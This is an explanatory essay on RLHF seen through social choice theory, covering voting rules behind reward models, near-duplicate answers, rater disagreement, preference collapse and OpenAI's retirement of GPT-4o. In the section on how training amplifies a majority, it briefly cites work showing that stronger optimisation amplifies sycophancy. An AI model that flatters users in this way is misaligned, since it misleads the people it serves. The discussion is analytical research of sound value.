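In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the Copeland rule to explain why RLHF has worked well in practice, even though the Borda rule can fail to pick a majority's first choice or a Condorcet winner. They argue that a second opinion on every pair would double the cost, so developers usually pay for only one. Each pair then has a result of 100 to 0, and the fitted scores follow the Copeland rule. If one answer wins all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest score. Xiao and colleagues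 call this success "largely incidental" and suggest that developers who collect several votes per pair should take the majority before fitting.

The mathematics is right, but I would not put much weight on it as an explanation, because one rater's label is a poor guide to what most of a population prefers. If a different random rater judges each pair in the example, answer a wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and answer b wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three labels form a cycle and all the answers tie. So a comes first less often than b, even though most raters like a best.

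A reward model also uses the same parameters for thousands of prompts, so it pools the labels on similar pairs. If 600 raters choose the blunter answer and 400 the gentler one across a thousand similar prompts, the model is in effect fitting a 60–40 split, and it again follows the Borda rule. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that raters largely agree on many tasks. When nearly everyone prefers the answer that follows the instructions, the Borda and Copeland rules both put it first.

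### Near-duplicate answers

Language models tend to write the same few answers in slightly different words, so a set of candidates often contains many near-copies. Suppose developers collect ten answers: four versions of a, five of b and one of c, with raters divided as before. Since c makes up only a tenth of the set, the versions of a get the highest scores. If the developers then add two paraphrases of c, its share rises to three in twelve, which is above a fifth. The versions of b now get the highest scores, even though the paraphrases add no information about what people want.

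The Copeland rule has a similar weakness. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three tie. If a near-copy of B is then added, and voters split evenly between B and the copy, A has two wins instead of one and comes first.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a condition for robustness to near-duplicate answers. Adding an answer very close to an existing one should give the two nearly equal scores and barely change any other score. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model fails this condition, and they propose a weighted version that meets it. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

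In one example, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Raters judge the two almost alike, so it hardly matters how the weight is split between them. The other two weights change little, to 0.34 and 0.24. The pair's combined weight rises from 0.375 to 0.42 because the copy is not in exactly the same place as the original.

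Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average score, but those about art came first once the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it is not evidence of how common the problem is.

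The remedy depends on a measure of similarity. In the Paris experiment, a second program turned each text into a long list of numbers, and the distance between two lists represented the difference between the texts. Two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point may be very close by this measure, even though one gives a safe dose and the other a fatal one. The guarantee assumes that raters' opinions change gradually with distance, which would be false in this case. The weights also depend on what counts as the space of possible answers. A strange answer can get a large weight just because it is far from all the others. Halpern and colleagues note that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but must specify when two answers count as close.

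### When the model overrules every rater

When each answer's score can be set independently, the fit at least respects unanimity. If every rater prefers x to y, then x does at least as well as y against any third answer and also wins their direct contest, so its average share of wins is higher. A real reward model instead calculates scores from features of the text, using parameters that all answers share, so it can score answers that nobody has rated. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that sharing parameters can break unanimity when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

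A version of their example uses two features, which could be detail and warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Sixty per cent of raters like both detail and warmth but care three times as much about warmth, so they rank the answers a, b, c. The other 40% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth, so they rank them c, b, a. As a result, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each by 60 to 40, and the best fit spaces the three answers equally. Their levels of detail are also equally spaced, so the fitted model puts all its weight on detail and none on warmth.

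Suppose each answer also has a variant with 0.01 less detail, and the variant of c is 0.005 warmer as well. Every rater prefers the variant of c to c, because the first group values the extra warmth more than the lost detail and the second group prefers less detail. The new votes barely change the fitted weights, so the model still scores mainly on detail and ranks the variant below c.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with the idea of a limited budget. Because raters disagree, the fit has to keep most score differences small. It reserves larger differences for the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are those between very different answers or those of a common type. Ranking an almost identical pair the wrong way round adds very little to the loss, even if the raters are unanimous.

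The problem can persist in more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy construct similar failures for scores given by polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Taking majority labels first doesn't remove it either, since Ge and colleagues prove that any rule which produces a weighted sum of features and uses only majority results must sometimes violate unanimity. They design a variant of the Copeland rule that respects unanimity by also using the pairs on which everyone agrees.

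The proofs do not show that such failures are frequent, because they concern worst cases and assume fixed features, while large reward models learn their features. Large groups of raters also seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding toxic language. A response could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher score. They find that weighted-sum models do respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. Real data will not meet these conditions, but the finding suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which pairs to show raters.

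### From scores to the finished model

The language model trained on these scores does not simply give the highest-scoring answer, because of the penalty for drifting from its starting point, known as *regularisation*. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(β × score)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The Borda ranking therefore determines which answers gain most relative to where they started, and the starting model still affects which answer is most common. Suppose the starting model gives a 60% of the time and b and c 20% each, and take the scores from the earlier example. With β at 1, a rises to 65% and b to 29%, so the majority's favourite stays on top. With β at 10, b rises to 88%.

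*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, proves that the Borda rule still fails key conditions of social choice theory when regularised. Regularisation does improve the properties of maximal lotteries, the rule behind a newer training method, Nash learning from human feedback. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), such guarantees depend on the type of penalty and do not carry over to every alternative.

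Regularisation can even cause an extra voter who ranks an answer first to hurt that answer, which cannot happen under the Borda rule. Holliday and colleagues studied this effect in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself and skips the separate reward model. In one case from the CoVal data, adding such a voter cut the answer's probability from 87% to 27%. The voter's ranking of the other answers changes their scores too, and a small change in those scores has a large effect if the starting model strongly favours one of those answers.

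At a common setting, this effect or its reverse, in which a last-place vote helps an answer, occurred in about 14–20% of the cases where a single voter could make a noticeable difference. Those cases made up at most 332 of the dataset's 1,399 sets of rankings. When Holliday and colleagues trained real models with DPO, nearly all the predicted reversals appeared. The reversals were negligible when the starting probabilities were equal, so they come mostly from the starting model's strong leanings.

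## Who does the rating, and why do raters disagree?

Any voting rule a company uses counts only the people who vote. Raters are few compared with users, and they often disagree. Averaging their votes removes disagreement caused by carelessness, but it also hides real conflict about what a good answer is. The two kinds of disagreement can look the same in a single round of votes, so companies need other evidence, such as whether a person's answer changes when they are asked twice.

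### Paid annotators

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) criticizes developers for training models on the preferences of a few thousand people and then releasing them to billions. Anthropic's HH dataset, which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harm, used far fewer people. Its 169,352 comparisons, all in English, came from 115 annotators, or almost 1,500 each on average. Ten annotators who dislike bullet points would therefore supply about 9% of the data.

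Public preference datasets rarely say who the raters were, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person completed a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with AI models, some on any subject, some on their values and some on a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers matched samples of 300 people in the US and 300 in the UK to census figures, but the full group leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

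Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries but more languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, paid them $28 to $90 an hour, and had many of them judge the same prompts. They compare the three datasets as follows.

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Not in English | Annotators per prompt |
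|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

All three leave out people who do no paid work online, and Community Alignment has no annotators from Africa or East Asia.

The choice of raters can change which model wins. In PRISM, Google's PaLM 2 drops four places when only US participants count, and Mistral 7B rises seven when only African participants do. Part of this is chance, because random samples of 100 people also reshuffle the top ten. Kirk and colleagues let small groups pick a model by average rating, then checked how the wider population had rated it. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose worse for the US population than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for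 people who were not white. The most popular model in the US sample was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

### Users, test groups and leaderboard voters

Rating buttons can reach more countries and languages than a hired panel, because anyone who uses the chatbot can press one. Few replies get a rating, though, and the count excludes users who never rate. Meta's hearts also clustered in uses such as companionship, so someone who uses the chatbot to check tax rules has little influence on the count.

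An A/B test includes these silent users if the company measures return visits. Random assignment also gives the test group roughly the same mix of ages, countries and languages as the users the company draws it from. But the test covers only current users, so a company that relies on A/B tests mostly learns what suits people who already like the chatbot enough to use it. The test misses people who gave up on the chatbot last year and people who never started, perhaps because it handles their language badly.

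People who vote on leaderboards are self-selected. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues described Chatbot Arena's users as a narrow community whose prompts were mainly about coding and other tasks. When they ranked models by the same method on Arena votes and on PRISM ratings, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and small open models such as Zephyr-7B did better. The difference in raters is only one possible reason. Topic and reply length could also have affected the rankings, since many PRISM participants talked about religion or abortion rather than code, and the researchers had told the models to keep their replies to 50 words.

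None of these groups includes people who don't use a model but are affected by it, such as a tenant whose landlord asks a chatbot for a stern letter about late rent.

### How heavy users gain weight

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ten visit every day and send 20 messages each time. The other 90 visit once a week and send 10 messages. Eight of the ten heavy users prefer a new, chattier model, and so do 30 of the 90 light users. If everyone rates the same share of replies, the week's result depends on whether the company counts users or ratings.

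| Unit | For the new model | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 100 | 38% |
| Visits | 86 | 160 | 54% |
| Messages | 1,420 | 2,300 | 62% |

The new model loses if each person counts once and wins if each visit or message does.

One argument for giving heavy users extra weight is that they have seen more of the model's faults. Counting messages also makes sense if the company wants the average message to go well. But a person who uses the chatbot once, to understand a cancer diagnosis, also has a lot at stake. Repeated votes from one person also provide less information about the population than the same number of votes from different people, so a company that treats them as independent will be too sure of its result.

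The simplest correction is to average each person's ratings first and then average across people. Researchers can also balance the data, as Kirk and colleagues did when they ranked models using only data from participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation.

### What raters disagree about

Raters may disagree because one of them misread an answer or clicked without reading. The prompt may be ambiguous, so that each rater interprets it differently. They may also differ in taste, such as how long they like answers to be, or in values, such as whether they think the chatbot should help with the request at all.

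Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to measure these causes. They used two datasets of mostly real user requests, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair). They counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different answers, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

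The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. The main causes are listed below, and a pair can have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
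| Mistake in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |

Most of this disagreement is a matter of taste. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. A typical ambiguous prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One answer described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command line, and both are fair readings of the prompt.

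The researchers did not ask the raters why they disagreed, so these figures rest on the researchers' own reading of the pairs. When three of the researchers labelled the same pairs, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The mistakes in the table are the AI's, which one rater may have caught and another missed. The method can't show how often a rater clicked the wrong button. Conflicts of value also look rare partly because people mostly ask chatbots for practical help and seldom ask about contested subjects such as abortion.

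PRISM is better suited to studying conflicts of value because it steered people towards contested subjects and recorded their backgrounds. But only one participant rated each conversation, so two people may score a model differently because they asked it different things. Zephyr-7B, for instance, did well on controversial topics and poorly in unguided chats. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for groups of nearly identical prompts. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious people had all asked whether God exists. They found that people still differed when they asked nearly the same question.

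Community Alignment removes that problem, since ten or more people judge the same answers, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words. Zhang, Milli and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, showing them answers written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 leading models were so similar that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Raters who choose from such a set may seem to agree because the answer some of them wanted isn't there.

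Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised that share to 60%, and Community Alignment used this method. As a result, its raters probably disagree more than they would over a chatbot's usual answers, so the dataset is a poor guide to how common disagreement is in everyday use.

Forced choices also exaggerate disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), raters could accept as many answers as they liked, and on 79% of prompts a majority accepted more than one. If those raters had to pick only one, some of the resulting splits would be between people who were content with either answer.

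### Asking the same person twice

As with the earlier 60–40 split, we can't tell careless raters from a real minority after one round of votes, but we can if the same people vote again. Suppose 80% of votes favour answer A over answer B. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake a fifth of the time, people will contradict their first vote in 32% of repeats. If a fifth of people really prefer B and nobody makes mistakes, that figure will be zero.

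In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time, the rate expected in the careless-rater case. When they had originally called an answer only slightly better, the rate was 58.6%. Ten people are too few for a firm estimate, but if 68% is roughly typical, two people with identical tastes could disagree on about a third of pairs, and raw disagreement between raters greatly overstates how much their preferences differ.

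Raters' mistakes also limit how accurate a reward model can be. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on PRISM correctly predicted the choices of unseen raters 64% of the time. If raters choose the wrong answer by mistake a fifth of the time, even a model that captured their preferences perfectly would predict only 80% of their choices.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers attributed 57% of the cases to the rater having no real preference, as with the greeting, and 32% to preferences that people form on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed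 balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 57% and 32% describe only the inconsistent cases. Some scores may also have differed because PRISM participants rated answers side by side, so the same greeting could look better or worse depending on the replies shown with it.

Having raters repeat their ratings does not reveal whether they interpret the instructions differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, their disagreement comes from the instructions, and a company that mistook it for a conflict of values would be solving the wrong problem.

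For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to try new models. A model tuned to each person's earlier ratings did only marginally better than one tuned to everyone's pooled ratings. Individual tastes may be less distinct, or less stable, than the raw disagreement suggests, or a median of 19 comparisons per person may be too few to learn from.

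### Do reward models predict minority raters worse?

A reward model can predict some groups' choices much less accurately than others', which we would not expect if disagreement were only noise spread evenly across groups. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that, on one benchmark, a standard reward model predicted 87.9% of choices correctly for users with common preferences and 56.7% for users with rare ones. On another, the figures were 78.8% and 31.5%, the latter worse than chance. Both benchmarks use simulated users whose preferences conflict by design, so the results show how a single score performs when people want opposite things, but not how often real people do.

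Evidence from real raters is harder to interpret. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on the English part of Community Alignment. The models did markedly worse on unseen raters with at most a secondary education, though these raters did not differ from the others in their English or their choice of topics. But almost all of them joined in a second round of recruitment, which Meta ran to reach less educated people, so the effects of education and recruitment round cannot be separated.

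*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested programs that classify posts as hateful or offensive. The programs matched the majority's label on about 80% of posts where annotators had agreed and 55–58% where they had not, a gap that isn't visible in the overall accuracy of 69–70%. But the majority's label is less reliable on disputed posts, so accuracy would be lower there even if every dissenter had been careless.

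Some studies define a minority of users by the ratings they give. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) used ratings that people gave during emotional support conversations. It assigned users to the minority if no more than 60% of their ratings were above three stars out of five, which covered 18.6% of conversations. This group may include both people who wanted a different kind of support and people who are hard to please. Both the minority and the majority gave higher ratings to emotional support than to questions and advice.

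These studies make it likely that reward models serve unusual preferences worse, because they fit one score to people who disagree. The studies do not yet give a reliable estimate of the gap among real users.

### What to average, discard and keep

Averaging ratings reduces error because independent errors tend to cancel. If each rater has a 70% chance of spotting which of two answers gives the correct drug dose, a majority of 11 raters will be right 92% of the time, and adding more raters brings that closer to 100%.

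Disagreement that comes from conflicting values doesn't average out as more people are asked. In an example from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people want a reply that draws on their faith while others want a secular one. If 60% prefer the secular reply, asking a thousand more people only measures the 60% more precisely, because there is no correct answer for the average to approach. Averaging is no better suited to ambiguous prompts, since the model could ask what the user meant.

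Some disagreement deserves no weight. A rater who prefers the answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital is making a factual error, not expressing a minority's values. Votes cast at random or to help the rater's employer deserve no weight either. Community Alignment used training, attention tests and human checks of written explanations to keep out careless work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete answers, failed attention checks and other odd behaviour.

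These filters are based on how a rater behaves. Filtering by distance from the majority is riskier because it treats an unusual preference as a fault. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the omitted judgements from the dataset's creators and found that taste and unclear prompts accounted for most of the disagreement.

Even a sensible filter, such as removing inconsistent raters, can change the outcome. In a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The change may be an improvement, but nobody has shown that it produces a better reward model.

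Replacing ordinary raters with experts doesn't eliminate disagreement either. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the judgments of the two crowd workers and two screened experts who rated each pair of responses in MultiPref. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. When the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, because many of these differences cancel out over thousands of pairs. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, there is an 86% chance that switching groups would change at least one model's rank.

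The safest policy is to discard only judgements that fail a check of the rater's own conduct, and to store the rest individually. A company that keeps only the majority's choice can't later find out whether the dissenters were careless. Training also needs to take account of how the stored votes split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models gave similar score gaps to contested and uncontested pairs of answers, even when trained on every rater's vote. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at identifying which pairs people would disagree about.

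## When does the majority's choice leave a minority badly served?

Even if a company counts every user once and records every vote correctly, the winning model can hurt the people who voted against it more than it helps those who voted for it. Votes don't show how much people care, and training can make a model always behave the way a narrow majority prefers. People with several unusual tastes may also lose repeatedly.

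### Votes leave out strength of preference

In the earlier example of a 60–40 vote, the new model won even though it lowered average benefit. If the 60% gain 1 unit each and the 40% lose 4, average benefit falls by 1. If the 40% lose only 0.1 each, the average rises by 0.56. The vote is 60–40 in both cases, so the company can't distinguish them by counting the votes differently.

Real votes are noisier than this, and the noise reveals a little about how strongly people feel. A person who barely prefers one answer picks the other nearly half the time, while a person with a strong preference almost never does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a company could work out how strongly a person felt by showing them the same pair many times. But companies usually pool a few votes from each of many people, and Halpern and colleagues show that two populations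 can then produce identical win rates and still differ in average benefit.

For example, suppose a new model makes 60% of users better off by 2 and 40% worse off by 4, measured on the scale of Bradley–Terry scores. It gets 53.6% of the votes, even though average benefit falls by 0.4. It would get the same share if every user gained 0.14. The formula levels off when preferences are strong. Someone who prefers the old model by 4 already picks it 98% of the time, so a preference of 40 would add almost no votes.

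According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can, under certain assumptions, distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two strongly opposed camps. The time raters take to choose may also indicate how strongly they prefer their choice.

### Distortion

Distortion puts a number on what this missing information can cost. Put each user's benefit from each model on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose a rule picks a winner from the votes alone. Its distortion on those votes is the largest possible value of

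(average benefit of the best model) / (average benefit of the winner)

over every set of benefits that could have produced the votes. The distortion of the rule itself is the worst value over all possible votes. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best model, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what they could have had.

Suppose users vote 60–40 for a new model over an old one. Comparing the models' average benefits in the worst case requires a further limit on benefits, because otherwise the 60% might get almost nothing from either model and the ratio between the averages could grow without end. One traditional limit is that each person's benefits from the two models add up to 1. In the worst case for the new model, the 60% get 0.5 from each model and barely prefer the new one, while the 40% get 1 from the old model and nothing from the new. The new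 model then averages 0.3 and the old one 0.7, a ratio of 2.3. If the company kept the old model, the worst case would be an average of 0.2, against 0.8 for the new one, a ratio of 4. The majority's choice is therefore safer when the company knows only the vote, although it may be badly wrong.

Gölz and colleagues adapt the measure to AI training by including noisy votes and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee the best average benefit, however many users take part. The unavoidable loss grows as people choose more consistently, because inconsistent choices reveal which preferences are weak.

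Distortion describes a worst case, so a high value does not mean that users usually lose that much. It also does not show who loses. Under a rule with a distortion of 1, a company would launch a model from which 60% of users gain 4 and 40% lose 1, because the average benefit rises by 2. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half, which has the same average. A company that wanted to protect the worse-off half could multiply benefits instead of adding them, which favours the first answer by 4 to 3. It would need to know the benefits to do so.

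### How training amplifies a majority

A company that trains on votes can make the minority's position worse. Suppose raters split 60–40 between two replies, A and B, and the reward model fits that split exactly. As explained earlier, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(β × score), where β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the trained model writes A this often:

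| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |

If 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B, a model trained on their preferences with no penalty to restrain it will write A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why training needs some restraint. It uses the term *preference collapse* for the near-disappearance of a minority's preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a more general result, that stronger optimisation increases any trait that is over-represented among high-scoring answers.

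The usual penalty can also cause collapse, because it keeps the trained model close to the starting model's tendencies. Suppose the starting model writes A 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer B. With β at 1, the trained model still writes A 98.5% of the time, so the majority loses out because of a tendency that the raters didn't choose.

Xiao, Li and colleagues looked for this in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and calculated how likely the starting model was to write one rather than the other. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more evenly spread. They then trained each model in the standard way and measured how far its probabilities were from the reward model's preferences, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The mismatch was 2.23 for Llama and 1.16 for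 OPT. A different penalty, which encourages variety, reduced it to 1.57 and 0.68. However, at one setting, the Llama version with the best match wrote answers about twice as long as the standard version's, and its text scored worse on a common measure of fluency.

This is decent evidence that standard training doesn't reproduce the split in the reward model, but weaker evidence that minority opinions vanish. The probability of a text shrinks with every added word, so a long answer can be far less likely than a short one that expresses the same view. Xiao, Li and colleagues suspect that length explains part of the imbalance. They also compared the trained models with a reward model, not with people.

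A model that matches the split in users' preferences does not necessarily satisfy more people. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a model that always writes A satisfies 60% of them. A model that writes A 60% of the time, at random, gives people the reply they want only 52% of the time, because it often gives A to users who want B and B to users who want A. The minority does benefit, since they get B 40% of the time and may get it by asking again when they don't. Matching is more clearly useful when a user asks for several options or wants to know what people think. On a question of fact, everyone should want the model to always give the correct answer.

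### Losing on several traits at once

A user whose tastes differ from the majority's in only one respect may hardly notice that the model was chosen to suit others. Gârbacea points out that a person in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that doesn't suit them on any of the three. If ten such traits each split users 60–40, independently of each other, about 17% of users are in the minority on six or more, and fewer than 1% are in the majority on all ten. If the traits go together, as they might among people who share a language or culture, the mismatches are concentrated among fewer users. In the extreme case, the same 40% of users are in the minority on all ten.

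Even a majority of users can lose on most traits. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this possibility in 1976, and it needs only five people:

| User | Length | Tone | Caveats | Traits the majority gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Formal | Few | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | Detailed | Casual | Few | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | Detailed | Formal | Many | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Brief | Casual | Many | 3 of 3 |
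| 5 | Brief | Casual | Many | 3 of 3 |

If the company settles each trait by majority vote, it builds a brief, casual model with many caveats. Users 1, 2 and 3 each dislike most of those traits. If every trait matters equally, all three would prefer a detailed, formal model with few caveats, which would win a direct vote by three to two. The brief model still does better on average, because it matches nine preferences in total and the detailed model matches six, but six of those nine belong to users 4 and 5.

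Users with less common tastes can get answers that suit them better by asking for a shorter or more formal answer, or by choosing one of the personalities that some chatbots offer, but users with typical tastes don't have to do this.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI twice withdrew a model that a small group of users badly wanted to keep. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Old conversations then opened in GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all", so people lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5.

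Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two sorts of complaint. Some people had built their workflows around the old models. Others felt they had lost someone, and one Reddit user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

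People who selected GPT-4o after that did not always get it. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as planned, fifteen days after announcing the change. It said that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers configure for a particular task. Developers kept access through the API, which lets them build other products on OpenAI's models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says that API access ends on 14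 January 2027.

### What the 0.1% figure counts

Only paying subscribers could select GPT-4o in its last months. They had to pay at least $20 a month and pick the model from a submenu for each new chat, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima. In enterprise and education workspaces, older models appear only if an administrator has switched them on, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

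A share of all users therefore understates demand. The total presumably included people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The 0.1% figure also omits people who used GPT-4o once a week and people who stopped using ChatGPT after August.

Press estimates of the number of people affected differ because OpenAI didn't say what total the 0.1% refers to. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated about 100,000 by assuming 100 million daily users. AIChief, following TechCrunch, estimated 800,000 from roughly 800 million weekly users. The *Journal* report says the number could be in the hundreds of thousands. The lowest estimate is probably too low, since it implies that only one in eight weekly users opened ChatGPT on a given day.

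Posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o suggest what these people valued, but not how many of them there were. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many complained about losing the ability to choose, and Lai argues that this loss turned private grievances into a protest about rights. The data show only that complaints about lost choice and language about rights tended to occur together.

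Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used an AI model to sort them. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count toward two reasons.

The accounts in Wu's collection posted about ten times each on average. That takes far more effort than pressing a thumbs-up, so the protest is rough evidence of how strongly people felt, which votes leave out. But a few hundred very active people can look like a large crowd. OpenAI gave way to the protest in August 2025, just after removing the model for everyone, but in January 2026 it relied on the usage count.

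### The case for fewer models

OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use, and it had made a similar argument after the August protest. In Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*, an OpenAI executive said people are "coming for a product, not a set of models" and compared ChatGPT to an operating system that hides its complicated settings from people who don't need them. The company also thought it had met much of the demand by making newer models warmer and easier to adjust.

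The company's choice may have raised average benefit even if GPT-4o's users lost a great deal. If 0.1% of users each lose some amount, the average still rises as long as everyone else gains more than about a thousandth of that amount, which a slightly better main model could provide.

But the other 99.9% were not using GPT-4o, so they gain only indirectly, from a simpler menu or from the time freed up for engineers. OpenAI has published no estimate of that gain. It also kept running versions of GPT-4o for developers, so removing the model from ChatGPT saved less than shutting it down entirely would have.

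### Outvoted, or at risk?

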